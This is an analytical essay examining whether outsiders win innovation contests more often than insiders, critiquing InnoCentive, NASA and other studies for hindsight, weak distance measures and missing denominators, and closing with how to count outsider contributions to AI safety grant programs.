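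Jeppesen and Lakhani defend the ratings by pointing out that most respondents had doctorates and that respondents spent an average of 43 hours on their solutions. This is good evidence that respondents understood the problems. But they may not have defined their fields equally broadly, since one chemist with a doctorate might name chemistry as their field and another might name indoles. Hindsight may also have affected their ratings.

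Working longer on an unfamiliar problem doesn't seem to have made it feel closer to the solver's own field, since hours worked and distance were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.024).

Jeppesen and Lakhani report that they took the results from InnoCentive's records and the distances from the survey. Respondents therefore couldn't invent wins, but a real win could still affect how they remembered the problem.

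### The interests solvers had registered

InnoCentive's records also allow the cruder measure used earlier, which is whether a solver had registered an interest in the problem's discipline. Solvers chose their interests when they signed up, so hindsight is much less of a concern.

The two measures barely agree. Respondents who had listed the problem's discipline gave an average distance of 2.7, and those who had not listed it gave 3.0, which still places the problem inside the boundary of their field (averages calculated from the published table).

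A match made people more likely to enter (coefficient 0.171, significant at the 1% level) but no more likely to win once they had entered (coefficient −0.033, standard error 0.175). The table covers the 12,786 downloaders in the study's entry equation and shows the arithmetic behind the earlier estimate that insiders won more often among everyone who opened a problem.

| | Discipline among interests | Discipline not among interests |
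|---|---|---|
| Downloaders | 4,744 | 8,042 |
| Submitters | 433 | 560 |
| Share of downloaders who submitted | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Winners, if submitters in both groups won equally often | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| Win rate among downloaders | 0.54% | 0.41% |

The numbers of downloaders and submitters come from published percentages. Jeppesen and Lakhani do not say how many of the 59 winners had a match, so the table assumes they divide in the same proportion as the submitters. About 12% of survey respondents in each group had won, which supports this assumption, but with so few winners the survey is also compatible with a gap of about seven percentage points in either direction. It therefore cannot rule out that submitters without a match won about 1.3 times as often as those with one (for example, 13.4% compared with 10.2%), which would be enough to eliminate the insiders' lead.

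The calculation also counts each person once, using a submission if they made one and the last problem they opened if they didn't. Counting every problem each person opened might give a different answer.

The ticked interests are a crude sign of expertise, but they carry some information. Someone who chose ten interests at random from the 56 that Lakhani and colleagues describe would match about 18% of problems, and the actual figure was 37%. The labels on the problems add further errors. Three problems listed in the 2006 draft require yeast strains with particular genes knocked out. Two are under molecular biology and one is under biochemistry, so a yeast geneticist who had ticked only molecular biology would be an insider for two of them and an outsider for the third. The list also puts a search for a drug-like inhibitor of egg and sperm formation under analytical chemistry.

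Neither measure is good enough to settle the matter. Anyone who cites the self-ratings as evidence that outsiders have an advantage should also mention that the study's other measure shows none.

### Outside what?

"Outsider" can mean someone who works outside the problem's labeled field (toxicology or food engineering, for example), someone who doesn't know the methods needed to solve it, or someone who hasn't met that particular problem before. People are often outsiders in one sense but not another. For example, someone from outside the labeled field may know the methods because they are common in their own field.

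Labels are the easiest measure of distance to change. *The Power of Open Innovation*, a set of NASA slides by Rader (2022), describes a search for a way to remove grease from potato chips. The existing method was to shake the chips mechanically. The task was restated for a wider audience as removing a viscous fluid from a delicate wafer, and a violinist won by proposing to vibrate the air around each chip at frequencies that would shake off the oil. The violinist was an outsider to food engineering but knew about resonance.

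In a more extreme example from the slides, the CIA wanted to track Russian actors in Crimea without revealing its purpose, so it publicly asked for a way to find a particular bison in Yellowstone from photographs on social media. Anyone who rated how far they were from the problem's field would have had the wrong field in mind.

Jeppesen and Lakhani's examples are mostly about methods. They cite a physicist who used principles of electromagnetism to solve a chemical engineering problem, and they describe the four winning solutions to the polymer delivery problem as "native" to the winners' backgrounds. They conclude that such solvers applied local knowledge to a problem in a relatively distant field. This is a sensible account of how outsiders win, but it means that "outsider" describes where the problem came from, and the winner may still have known a lot about what the solution needed.

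A separate survey question measured familiarity with the particular problem. Respondents rated their experience with similar problems from 1 (completely new) to 7 (they had seen the exact problem before), and the average was 4.0. Familiarity and distance overlapped only partly, so some people must have met similar problems outside their field, or new ones inside it.

Winners' use of earlier work also shows why the distinction matters. As noted earlier, 72.5% of surveyed winners built at least partly on existing solutions, but very few had a solution ready to submit. In the draft, 13 of the 22 winners who used earlier work of their own made major changes to it. Only two reused their own solution unmodified, and one of those also drew on someone else's work.

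Rader overstates this in the slides, claiming that 75% of successful solvers "already knew the solution". Rader also credits the study with finding that people outside a challenge's technical domain produced 70% of successful solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani give no such figure, and neither of their measures supports it. Most surveyed winners placed their problem inside their field or at its boundary, and the published correlation implies that about 53% of them had not listed the problem's discipline as an interest.

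### The crystallographer

The toxicology problem that the crystallographer solved may have been closer to crystallography than its label suggests. Lakhani and colleagues do not identify it, but their list includes only three toxicology problems. One is a request for an insect strain that resists an insecticide. The other two are requests for the origin and "toxicologic significance" of something seen in cells, which fits the story. One of these concerns abnormally large mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy) in liver cells, and the other concerns "paracrystalline arrays" in mitochondria, which are regular, crystal-like structures.

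If the firm needed someone to explain the regular array inside a cell, a protein crystallographer was an obvious person to ask, because her training was in how proteins pack into such arrays. She would have been close to an insider on the question, though an outsider to toxicology. If the problem was the enlarged mitochondria, her success is more surprising.

Either way, the case is good evidence that a firm can look for help in the wrong field, since this one had not expected an answer based on crystallography. But we can't learn much from it about how outsiders do in contests, because she probably had very few rivals, and perhaps none. The three toxicology problems drew an average of one submission each, and the seekers paid for solutions to two of them.

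### The radio engineer

NASA's best-known outsider is Bruce Cragin, a retired radio-frequency engineer. In 2010 he won $30,000 for a method of forecasting solar particle events, bursts of radiation from the Sun that can endanger astronauts. *NASA's New Innovation Framework* (Bingham and Spradlin, 2011) quotes the federal government's chief technology officer as saying that the idea "blew away the others". Government Executive stresses that Cragin was not an aerospace expert.

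That is true, but the problem did not mainly require aerospace expertise. NASA's *Success Story* describes a request for any method of forecasting these events from current or past observations. Stephen Shapiro, an innovation consultant, heard the NASA director responsible describe the contest in a talk. He writes in *Open Innovation @NASA* that the agency deliberately posed the problem as one of mathematical modeling instead of solar activity. Radio engineers spend much of their careers extracting signals from noisy data, so the solver was not obviously far from that problem. InnoCentive says he proposed using data collected on the ground.

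Cragin also knew some of the relevant physics. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quote him as saying that he had not worked in solar physics as such but had thought a lot about magnetic reconnection, the process in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin, releasing energy. Reconnection is central to the theory of solar flares. His job title put him well outside the field, although by his own account he had already been thinking about the mechanism behind the events he was trying to predict.

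This contest also had few competitors. Federal News Network's *Crowdsourcing Solar Flare Predicition* (2010) reports that 579 people considered the challenge and five entered. *Open Innovation at NASA*, by Davis, Richard and Keeton, counts 11 submissions, which is probably the better figure because Davis led the directorate that ran the contest. None of these accounts gives the other entrants' fields, so they don't show whether Cragin beat solar physicists or other engineers.

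The method may also have been less of a breakthrough than the story suggests. NASA had asked for 50% accuracy, and Davis and colleagues report that Cragin's solution reached 85% up to eight hours ahead. But in their table of results, they report that the resulting model was right about 95% of the time "with an equally high false alarm rate", and they suggest combining it with other models. Most days have no such event, so a forecaster who never predicted one would also be right most of the time.

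Some of the evidence for outsiders in these contests measures distance from NASA instead of distance from a field. NASA reports that 81% of surveyed solvers across seven contests had never responded to a government request for proposals. That group would include a professor of solar physics who had never bid for a government contract. (Government Executive applies the same percentage to 7,500 entrants in the solar contest alone, which cannot be right.)

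*NASA Open Innovation Competition Delivers Three Winning Solutions* (Sturm and Larson, 2010) describes another winner, Alex Altshuler, as someone NASA might never have found without the contest. He designed a compact exercise machine for astronauts. He was new to NASA, but SpaceNews gives his profession as mechanical engineer, so he already knew about machines. Davis and colleagues describe the winner of a partial award for food packaging as a Russian materials scientist who found a flexible graphite in an industry unrelated to food. He was an outsider to food packaging, and his material was new to the people working on it, but choosing materials was his job. In later tests, the graphite broke apart too easily to replace the existing packaging.

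### An older dispute

Sociologists of science faced the same difficulty long before InnoCentive. Jeppesen and Lakhani quote Joseph Ben-David's *Roles and Innovations in Medicine* (1960) for the view that inventions usually come from "men who are not engaged in the occupation which is affected by them". The claim is about outsiders' share of wins, with outsiders defined by occupation. By this definition, Louis Pasteur was an outsider to medicine because he was a chemist. But he had studied microbes in fermentation for years before he turned to human disease, so he was hardly new to the relevant subject.

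Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh tested the idea on X-ray astronomy in *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983) and were skeptical of it. The field they chose shows how much depends on the definition of an outsider. Physicists who had studied cosmic rays and flown instruments on rockets did much of the founding work in the early 1960s. They were outsiders to astronomy but experts in detecting radiation. Nobody had yet trained as an X-ray astronomer, so all of the founders could count as outsiders, or none of them.

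Dean Simonton and Roger Handberg each published a short reply in 1984. Simonton asked in his title whether the effect was "all that marginal", and Gieryn and Hirsh answered both replies. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention the exchange as a debate about how to measure marginality and how much it matters, and they cite Handberg when they introduce self-perceived distance. The precedent for their seven-point question therefore came from one side of a dispute about measurement.

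The other studies they cite have similar trouble defining the boundaries of a field. One is about protein crystallography, where they say the major innovators tended to be marginal to the field. Protein crystallography applies X-ray methods from physics to molecules from biology, so its founders had to come from other fields. Half a century later, it is treated as a field of its own, and a protein crystallographer is the standard example of an outsider to toxicology.

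### Better ways to measure distance

The easiest improvement would have been for InnoCentive to ask solvers to rate their distance from the field earlier, as soon as they had read the full problem statement. Solvers would not yet have known the result, and the ratings would have included people who never submitted anything.

Even if asked earlier, some people would define their fields more broadly than others. Survey researchers handle this problem with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom every respondent rates on the same scale. For example, if one respondent rates an enzyme specialist's distance from an organic synthesis problem as 3 and another rates it as 6, the researchers can adjust the two respondents' self-ratings to account for the difference. Alternatively, independent scientists could use each solver's résumé to rate the solver's distance from the problem,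 without knowing who had won.

Publications offer a measure that needs no ratings. Researchers can count a solver's papers in each field, count the papers relevant to the problem in the same way, and compare the two lists of counts, *a* and *b*:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two counts for each field and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *a*. The distance is 0 if the two lists have the same proportions and 1 if they have no field in common.

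Suppose a solver has written eight papers in crystallography and two in biochemistry. The background reading for a problem is one paper in crystallography, four in biochemistry and five in toxicology. The distance between the solver's papers and the background reading is 0.70. The solver's winning solution cites six papers in crystallography, three in biochemistry and one in toxicology, so the distance between the solver's papers and the solution is 0.03. Calculating both distances would distinguish solvers who are far from a problem's label from those who are far from the methods that solve it. If Jeppesen and Lakhani are right about how outsiders win, successful outsiders should be far from the problem and close to their own solution.

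Researchers can also measure distance by comparing the wording of a solver's papers or patents with the wording of the problem statement and the submission. This avoids sorting papers into fields, but it makes the result depend on vocabulary. A potato chip problem described as removing a viscous fluid from a delicate wafer would probably look closer to semiconductor manufacturing than to potato chips, so researchers would need the seeker's original description as well as the version that solvers saw.

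Both methods would remove hindsight and apply one definition of a field to everyone. They would also cover many people who opened a problem but did not enter, so researchers could include distance in the equation for who enters. But they work only for people who have left a written record. Many industrial chemists publish little because their employers keep their work secret, and a third of the InnoCentive respondents had no doctorate. If researchers dropped everyone without publications, they might lose the outsiders they wanted to study, and if they treated those people as distant from every field, they would count experienced chemists as outsiders. Even a complete list of papers can miss what someone knows, since a radio engineer who has thought a lot about magnetic reconnection but never written about it would look the same as one who has never heard of it.

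## Comparing the result with later studies

The InnoCentive finding is based on fewer than 40 winners, so it needs checking against new data. Researchers have since asked later InnoCentive solvers the same question about distance, tracked everyone who registered for a NASA contest, and measured how well scientists do when they change field. None of the later contest studies described here found that outsiders in general won more often than insiders. But most of these studies are small, measure distance differently or have no insiders for comparison, so they weaken the original claim without refuting it.

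### The same question on the same platform

Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, came closest to repeating the original study. They emailed 3,005 people who had entered InnoCentive contests between December 2009 and May 2012 and asked them to rate their distance from a problem on the same seven-point scale. Like the original researchers, they included only scientific problems that called for a solution on paper or in the laboratory. They got 744 replies and analyzed the 230 from people whose contest already had a winner. Their main regression covers 218 of these.

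The study found no overall effect of distance, with an odds ratio of 0.99 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.29). The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of winning change, apparently for each step up the scale, so 1 means no change.

The original result looks less different when it is converted to the same units. The odds ratio per step is about 1.16 for the straight-line trend in the 2010 table and about 1.25 for the regression in the 2006 draft (both derived). Both figures fall inside the new interval, so the second survey is compatible with an effect as large as the original one. It is also compatible with no effect or a modest advantage for insiders.

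A rough average of the two surveys' estimates, weighted towards the more precise one, is 1.10 per step, with a 95% range of 0.95 to 1.29. For a submitter with a 12% chance of winning, this would add about one percentage point per step. The average is only a guide, because Acar and van den Ende's estimate controls for hours worked, breadth of search and the number of competing submissions, while the figure of 1.16 is a simple trend.

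The later survey avoids two problems with the original. Respondents all reported on their latest submission, so frequent entrants had no extra chances to count as winners. The survey also left out contests without a winner, so outsiders could not look better just by choosing easier problems. The trend disappeared, as we would expect if these biases had produced it. But the gap between the two estimates is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it equally well.

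Three quarters of those emailed did not reply, and the survey still relies on submitters' own ratings, many of them probably made after the result.

Hours worked again predicted winning, with an odds ratio of 3.45 for each unit on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.013). This is the only pattern that clearly appears in both surveys. As before, the hours may not have caused the wins.

Acar and van den Ende also interviewed the InnoCentive employees who passed messages between seekers and solvers. One told them that to win, "you do not just need a solution but the most novel solution". This is second-hand evidence about seekers, but it supports Jeppesen and Lakhani's suspicion that firms favored solutions unlike their own attempts. Such a preference should have helped outsiders if their solutions were more novel, but they did not win more often.

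### When distance seemed to help

Distance made no difference on average, but Acar and van den Ende found that it went with winning for some people and with losing for others, depending on how long they had worked and how widely they had searched. They measured breadth by asking each person to rate the range of domains they had drawn on, from a single domain (1) to a wide variety (7).

| | Drew on few domains | Drew on many domains |
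|---|---|---|
| Worked many hours | Outsiders won more often | Insiders won more often |
| Worked few hours | Little difference | Little difference |

This pattern is a three-way interaction, meaning that hours change the effect of distance, and how they change it depends on how widely the person searched.

Acar and van den Ende's explanation can be roughly illustrated by a physicist and a chemist who each spend 100 hours on a chemistry problem. The physicist already sees the problem differently from most chemists but has to learn enough chemistry to make the idea work, and also reading about biology and materials science would use up that time. The chemist knows the chemistry but may be stuck on the usual approach, so looking into other fields could help. If either of them gives up after two hours, the search strategy hardly matters.

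The researchers had predicted the pattern, and it is statistically significant (odds ratio 0.48, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.82, p = 0.008). But a single result like this is only weak evidence. The width of the published intervals suggests that only about 20 of the 218 people had won. Splitting people into high and low on distance, hours and breadth makes eight groups, which would average two or three winners each, so a few different outcomes could change the pattern.

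The implied effect is also very large. Combining the published coefficients suggests that, among people who worked long hours, one standard deviation of distance multiplied the odds of winning by about five for those who searched narrowly and roughly halved them for those who searched widely. Effects this large in small samples usually shrink in replications.

Hindsight could also have produced the pattern. Outsiders who won might remember bringing one good idea from their own field and so report a narrow search. Insiders who won might remember looking beyond the field, since that would explain why they beat other insiders. Acar and van den Ende argue that biases in self-reports are unlikely to create an interaction when the outcome comes from company records. That is true of biases that affect everyone equally, but winners and losers may remember their searches differently. They also say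 that their data cannot establish cause, and they recommend experiments. Until someone runs one, the interaction is a reasonable hypothesis about which outsiders succeed, but a poor basis for advice on how to search.

Vrolijk's doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Better Understanding of Solving Complex Problems Through Innovation Contests* (2022), cites both this study and the original as support for the view that people somewhat removed from a problem's domain are more likely to win. The original study did find this, but this study found an odds ratio of 0.99.

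### A NASA contest that tracked everyone who registered

The field experiment that Topcu and colleagues analyzed has a better denominator than either InnoCentive survey. NASA and the freelancing website Freelancer.com ran a series of contests to design a robotic arm for Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The researchers recorded the education and experience of all 9,215 people who registered. Experts from NASA and George Washington University judged that 85 of them (0.9%) had submitted a complete and potentially useful design. This rate is not directly comparable with InnoCentive's, because a design could count as useful without winning a prize.

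The contests mirrored an internal NASA project, and Topcu and colleagues write that many of the crowd's solutions outperformed the agency's existing ones. They take this from an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Who Is in the Crowd?* (Szajnfarber and colleagues, 2020), and do not give the number. Even if it was large, the comparison is between the best of several thousand people's efforts and the work of one internal project. This is good evidence that the contests were useful to NASA, but it does not show that a typical entrant was better than, or even close to, a typical NASA engineer.

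The study also doesn't give a success rate for insiders. It compares the crowd's age, sex, education and experience with those of 10,743 NASA employees, but not all of those employees had tried to design the arm.

The experiment also provides no direct evidence about distance from the field. Topcu and colleagues treat education, years of experience and the number of fields a person has worked in as signs of "knowledge distance", but none of these distinguishes a roboticist from a lawyer. Everyone who entered was an outsider to NASA's internal project, but some of the 85 were probably experts in robotics.

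The data can show whether less experienced people did better or worse. About 65% of registrants had under five years of professional experience, compared with about 55% of those who produced useful designs. The success rates, derived from rounded percentages, are therefore about 0.8% for the less experienced and 1.2% for everyone else. The difference is not statistically significant, and a 0.8% success rate among newcomers is not negligible. People whose education had ended with high school produced about a fifth of the useful designs but made up about 30% of registrants, so they succeeded less often than average.

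People who had worked in several fields did better. Those with experience in five fields succeeded at almost twice the average rate, since their share of the successful group was almost twice their share of registrants. In the InnoCentive survey, winners had tended to list slightly fewer scientific interests. Ticking a box for an interest is much easier than working in a field, so the two measures are different, but the contrast is still a reason not to rely on the InnoCentive pattern.

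The InnoCentive result on women did not reappear either. Women made up a smaller share of the people with useful designs than of registrants, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). It is closer to the equal win rates of women and men among InnoCentive's downloaders than to women's large advantage among the survey respondents.

### Which teams won NASA's larger contests

Vrolijk interviewed 60 teams from seven of NASA's Centennial Challenges, which are among the agency's most demanding contests. The challenges included building small satellites, 3D-printing habitats for Mars and converting carbon dioxide into glucose, and their prize funds ranged from $50,000 to $5.5 million. Eighteen of the teams had won a first prize and eight had won a smaller one.

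Vrolijk sorted the teams in three separate ways. Teams with no substantial ties to the space industry counted as distant. Teams that already knew the problem or the technology counted as "peak neighbors", meaning they started close to a good solution. Teams that entered to start a business, develop a technology or establish themselves in a new industry counted as "opportunists". The table adds the win rates and the figures for the remaining teams, calculated from the published counts.

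| Type of team | Teams | First prizes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the space industry | 34 | 9 | 26% |
| Inside the space industry | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| Already familiar with the problem | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| Not familiar with it | 39 | 12 | 31% |
| Opportunists | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| All others | 28 | 6 | 21% |

Outsiders to the industry won slightly less often than insiders. But with only 18 winners, the data are compatible with outsiders having anywhere from a fifth to twice the insiders' odds of winning, so the difference is hardly evidence that outsiders do worse.

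Vrolijk's main conclusion is about opportunists and relies on shares of wins. In the published version, Vrolijk and Szajnfarber describe their new category as a better predictor of success than the older ones and report that most winners were opportunists. Opportunists did take 12 of the 18 first prizes, but they were also 32 of the 60 teams, so they would have taken between nine and ten if all teams had won equally often. Peak neighbors look worst by this count, with only six first prizes, mostly because there were only 21 of them. Their win rate was almost the same as that of teams new to the problem.

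Opportunists still have a higher win rate than the others. The difference in first prizes could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.26, derived). 56% of opportunists won a prize of any kind, compared with 29% of the others, and this gap is less likely to be due to chance (p of about 0.04). If the pattern is real, commitment may matter more than distance, which would fit the results for hours worked at InnoCentive. A team that has already won, or is doing well, may also be more inclined to describe the contest as the start of something bigger.

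Winners are overrepresented in the sample. Almost a third of the interviewed teams had won a first prize. In the habitat contest alone, 60 teams took part and Vrolijk's sample includes 22. According to the dissertation, only a few of those 60 came from the space industry, so most of the losing teams missing from the sample were probably outsiders. Including them would lower the outsiders' win rate.

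Distance also means something different here. A construction company with years of experience in 3D printing buildings would count as distant because it had never worked on spacecraft. Teams could also hire the expertise they lacked. One member of a habitat team, whose background was entirely in 3D printing, told Vrolijk that the team had hired them specifically for the contest. A team from outside an industry may therefore win with the help of a specialist in exactly the right technology.

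NASA's specialists learned from the habitat contest. One team printed horizontally in midair without supports, which the specialists had thought impossible, and NASA bought a batch of one winner's printing material for its own printers. Teams and their NASA partners received more than $15 million for later projects. These are good reasons for NASA to run such contests. But Vrolijk does not report how NASA's own engineers would have done under the same rules, so we can't calculate an insider success rate from this contest.

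### Contests designed for outside programmers

The most impressive results for outsiders come from coding contests in biology. In 2013, Lakhani and a new group of colleagues published the results of a contest in immunogenomics, the study of the genes behind the immune system. Programmers on the website TopCoder wrote software to label the pieces of DNA that human T cells recombine. Good and Su (2013) report in *Crowdsourcing for Bioinformatics* that the contest took two weeks and $6,000 to produce thirty algorithms better than the state of the art. According to *Changing the rules of the game*, some entries were more than 1,000 times faster than existing methods, and some came close to the highest accuracy the test data allowed.

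A thousandfold improvement is large enough that no significance test is needed. But the organizers specifically invited algorithm specialists from outside biomedicine, so the contest compared the best entries from those specialists with software that biologists were already using. This doesn't show how outsiders perform relative to insiders, because the biologists were not competing for the prize and may never have had much reason to make the software faster.

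The programmers also may not have been outsiders to the task. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* describes a later genetics contest whose organizers wanted a faster version of one calculation in PLINK, a program for analyzing genetic data. To attract people who knew no genetics, they stated the problem in general mathematical terms and replaced the genetic data with plain numbers. They also extracted the relevant function from about 98,000 lines of code so that contestants could run it on its own. Entries earned points for speed and had to match PLINK's results to within 0.1%.

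After this, contestants needed skill at making numerical code run fast. The problem as posted was within a programmer's field, even if the programmer knew no genetics, because the organizers had found a part of their research that suited programmers. This is a sensible way to run a contest, and it probably explains much of the outsiders' success.

Later results from the same kind of contest are similarly encouraging and selective. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* covers three contests whose solutions beat established algorithms for grouping antibodies, estimating missing gene activity data and searching a database called the Connectivity Map. The paper presents them as successful examples for other researchers to follow. Because the three were chosen as successes, they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

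Experiments can avoid some of these problems by recruiting people from inside and outside a field and setting them the same task. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014) did this for new product ideas. They found that people from analogous markets, which have a similar problem in a different setting, gave more novel ideas than people from the product's own market, but their ideas had less potential for immediate use. This supports the theory that outsiders think differently. Whether they would win a contest depends on how much the seeker values novelty over immediate usefulness. An idea is also much easier to produce than a working solution, and Vrolijk cautions that contests for consumer products and conceptual designs differ from those for complex engineering.

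### Scientists who change field

Research careers provide a different kind of evidence. Scientists who move into a new field are outsiders there, at least at first, and universities and journals keep records of many who do badly as well as those who do well.

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports that the further scientists moved from their past work, the less impact their new work had and the less success they had in getting it published. Hill and colleagues found some support for the explanation that these scientists leave behind expertise, reputation and professional contacts. Part of the penalty would then not apply to a contest with anonymous judging, where reputation and contacts count for little.

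An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes reviews of research, praised the study's data and broad applicability but raised the concern that changes in what journals prefer, or in when scientists receive their rewards, might explain some of the decline. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far a scientist had moved, and thought the benefits of moving needed more attention. Publication records also omit projects that newcomers abandoned before writing anything up.

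*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) looks at people who change field before they have much reputation to lose. It analyzes all 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's most recent degree was in a different subject from the program. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects using the text of about ten million published abstracts, so the measure did not depend on applicants' own ratings or on hindsight.

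Applicants from more distant fields were less likely to be admitted. After allowing for grades, test scores and other characteristics, the chance of admission was 0.8 percentage points lower for an average change of field, against a base rate of 15%. A drop of 0.06 in grade point average would reduce the chance by about as much. Applicants who changed field also had slightly lower grades.

Outsiders who were admitted did no better on the whole than other students. At any given time, a student who had made an average change of field was about 11% less likely to graduate than one who had stayed in the same field, and the two groups had similar numbers of publications and citations. If the lower admission rate had come from prejudiced committees holding outsiders to a higher standard, those admitted should on the whole have done better. This argument has the same weakness as the outcome test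 for lending, because the two groups may have had different mixes of strong and weak applicants. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the university was turning away unusually promising outsiders.

Xiang and colleagues also tested whether changing field leads to more failures but also more great successes. This is the most relevant question for broadcast search, where a seeker needs one excellent solution and can ignore the rest. They checked whether students from other fields were more likely to be in the top 20% of their cohort for publications or citations, and found no reliable difference. But contests are more selective than that. Only 6% of InnoCentive's submitters won anything, and only 1% of registrants in the Astrobee contests produced a useful design. If one field-changer in 500 has a brilliant idea that no insider would have had, this test would not detect it.

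The admission penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants who had a letter of recommendation from someone who published in the new field. This difference was not statistically significant with the main measure of distance, but it was with both alternative measures. It fits the idea that a successful outsider has to be relevant as well as different. Such a letter may show that the applicant has already worked with people in the field and is therefore less of an outsider than their degree suggests.

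### Where the results conflict

The studies differ in what they count as success, whom they include and what they mean by distance.

| Study | Problems | Denominator | Measure of distance | Result for outsiders | Main selection effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeppesen and Lakhani | 93 InnoCentive problems, 2001–2005 | 320 submitters who answered a survey | Self-rating, 1 to 7 | Win rate about 9% at one end of the scale, 18% at the other | Outsiders who read the problem and did not enter |
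| Acar and van den Ende | InnoCentive contests with a winner, 2009–2012 | 230 submitters who answered a survey | Same self-rating | No overall trend | Same, plus a low response rate |
| Topcu and colleagues | NASA contests to design a robotic arm | 9,215 registrants | None by field; education and experience only | 85 useful designs, no comparison by field | Who chose to register |
| Vrolijk | Seven large NASA contests | 60 interviewed teams | Ties to the space industry | 26% won, compared with 35% of insiders | Too many winners among those interviewed |
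| Lakhani's immunogenomics contest | One coding problem | Programmers from outside biomedicine | None; all were outsiders | Thirty algorithms better than the state of the art | A problem chosen to suit programmers |
| Franke, Poetz and Schreier | Ideas for new products | People recruited to give ideas | Own market or an analogous one | More novel, less ready to use | Who agreed to take part |
| Hill and colleagues | Scientific research | Scientists' new work | Departure from their past work | Lower impact | Projects that nobody wrote up |
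| Xiang and colleagues | Doctoral study at one university | 171,347 applications | Text-based distance between subjects | Fewer admitted, slower to graduate | Who applied and, for later results, who got in |

The contest studies conflict less than the table suggests. Ordinary chance variation would explain the gap between the two InnoCentive surveys, and Vrolijk's figures are too imprecise to contradict either. Different denominators explain little of the gaps among these three studies, because all three start with people who entered and then answered questions. The coding contests seem to favor outsiders much more strongly, but their denominators include no insiders.

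The results from contests and careers are harder to reconcile. In contests where the two were compared, outsiders did about as well as insiders, though with considerable uncertainty, while scientists who changed field did worse. The denominators could account for part of this difference. Someone who opens an InnoCentive problem can see whether anything they know applies to it and leave freely if not, in which case the surveys don't count them. Someone who changes field for a doctorate has to commit before knowing whether their old knowledge will help, and the university's records include everyone who applied. If InnoCentive had recorded the distance of every downloader, its results might have looked more like those from careers. The rough comparison of downloaders by registered interests, which favored insiders, is consistent with this.

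Denominators can't be the whole explanation, however. The enrolled doctoral students had chosen to apply and then been admitted, so they were more heavily filtered than InnoCentive's submitters. Those from other fields still graduated more slowly than their peers and published no more. If filtering were enough to give outsiders an advantage, these students should have had one.

The other reason is probably that the work differs. A doctoral student needs general knowledge of the field that takes years to acquire, including how to find a problem worth working on. In a contest, the seeker has already framed the problem, so one relevant method may be enough. If this explanation is right, outsiders should do worse in contests that require more knowledge of the field, but none of these studies tested that.

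## Building a fair denominator for outsider contributions to AI safety

None of the studies described so far is about AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Someone who cites InnoCentive to encourage outsiders to enter the field is therefore making a prediction. Several organizations have held open calls for ideas or research plans in AI safety and published some of the numbers. Readers can use these to calculate the success rate for all entries, but not for outsiders' entries alone.

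### Six decisions to make before counting

Anyone who wants to cite contest results in favor of outsiders in AI safety should make six decisions, ideally before looking at who won:

1. Write down the exact claim. One example is enough to show that an outsider has won an AI safety prize. Showing that outsiders win more often than insiders takes four numbers, the entries and the wins for each group.
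2. Name the population. It could be everyone who could have tried, everyone who tried, or everyone who got funding. At InnoCentive, the win rate was about 80 times as high among submitters as among registered solvers.
3. List every problem on offer, including those nobody solved, and note who chose them. Organizers tend to post problems that they can explain and judge.
4. Define "outsider" in a way that someone else could apply to every entrant.
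5. Decide what counts as a contribution and who will judge it. Winning a prize, getting a grant and inventing a method that AI developers go on to use are very different achievements.
6. Choose a group of insiders for comparison, and check that they had the same problem, time and money.

Defining an outsider is harder in AI safety than in chemistry, because the field is young and many of its researchers trained in something else. An outsider could be someone who has never published on AI safety, someone with no training in machine learning, or someone who doesn't work for an AI company or a safety organization. If a researcher tries all three definitions on the same results and reports the one with the biggest gap, the chance of reporting a difference significant at the 5% level could be as high as 14% even when outsiders and insiders are equally good (1 − 0.95³, if the three comparisons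 are independent).

A recent example of a stated denominator comes from mathematics. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, published the same month, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried, a rate that readers could not have calculated from the manuscripts alone. The figure combines full solutions with partial progress and depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, but readers can at least see how many attempts produced no progress.

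### What the open calls have published

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a grant program called the Alignment Project with several other funders in July 2025. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, the institute sought researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications.

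Those 60 grants can't be counted as 60 successes for outsiders. A grant pays for research that people have yet to do, so winning one doesn't mean solving a problem in AI safety. Some of the grantees were also insiders by almost any definition. One was LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, which is developing an AI system designed to be safe. The institute does say that the projects span fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and the grantees include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules, incentives and information shape behavior.

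Even Bergemann and Morris are outsiders only in a limited sense. They plan to apply their own specialty to AI, so they are new to the problem but experts in the method, like many of InnoCentive's winners. They are also professors at leading universities, so their success is weak evidence of how an amateur working alone would do.

A funding rate also depends on how much money is available. The UK AI Security Institute reports a first-round total of over £27 million for over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. About £12 million of this came from contributions announced after the launch. With only the original £15 million and the same average grant, the institute could have funded about 33 projects, and the success rate for the same applications would have been about 4%.

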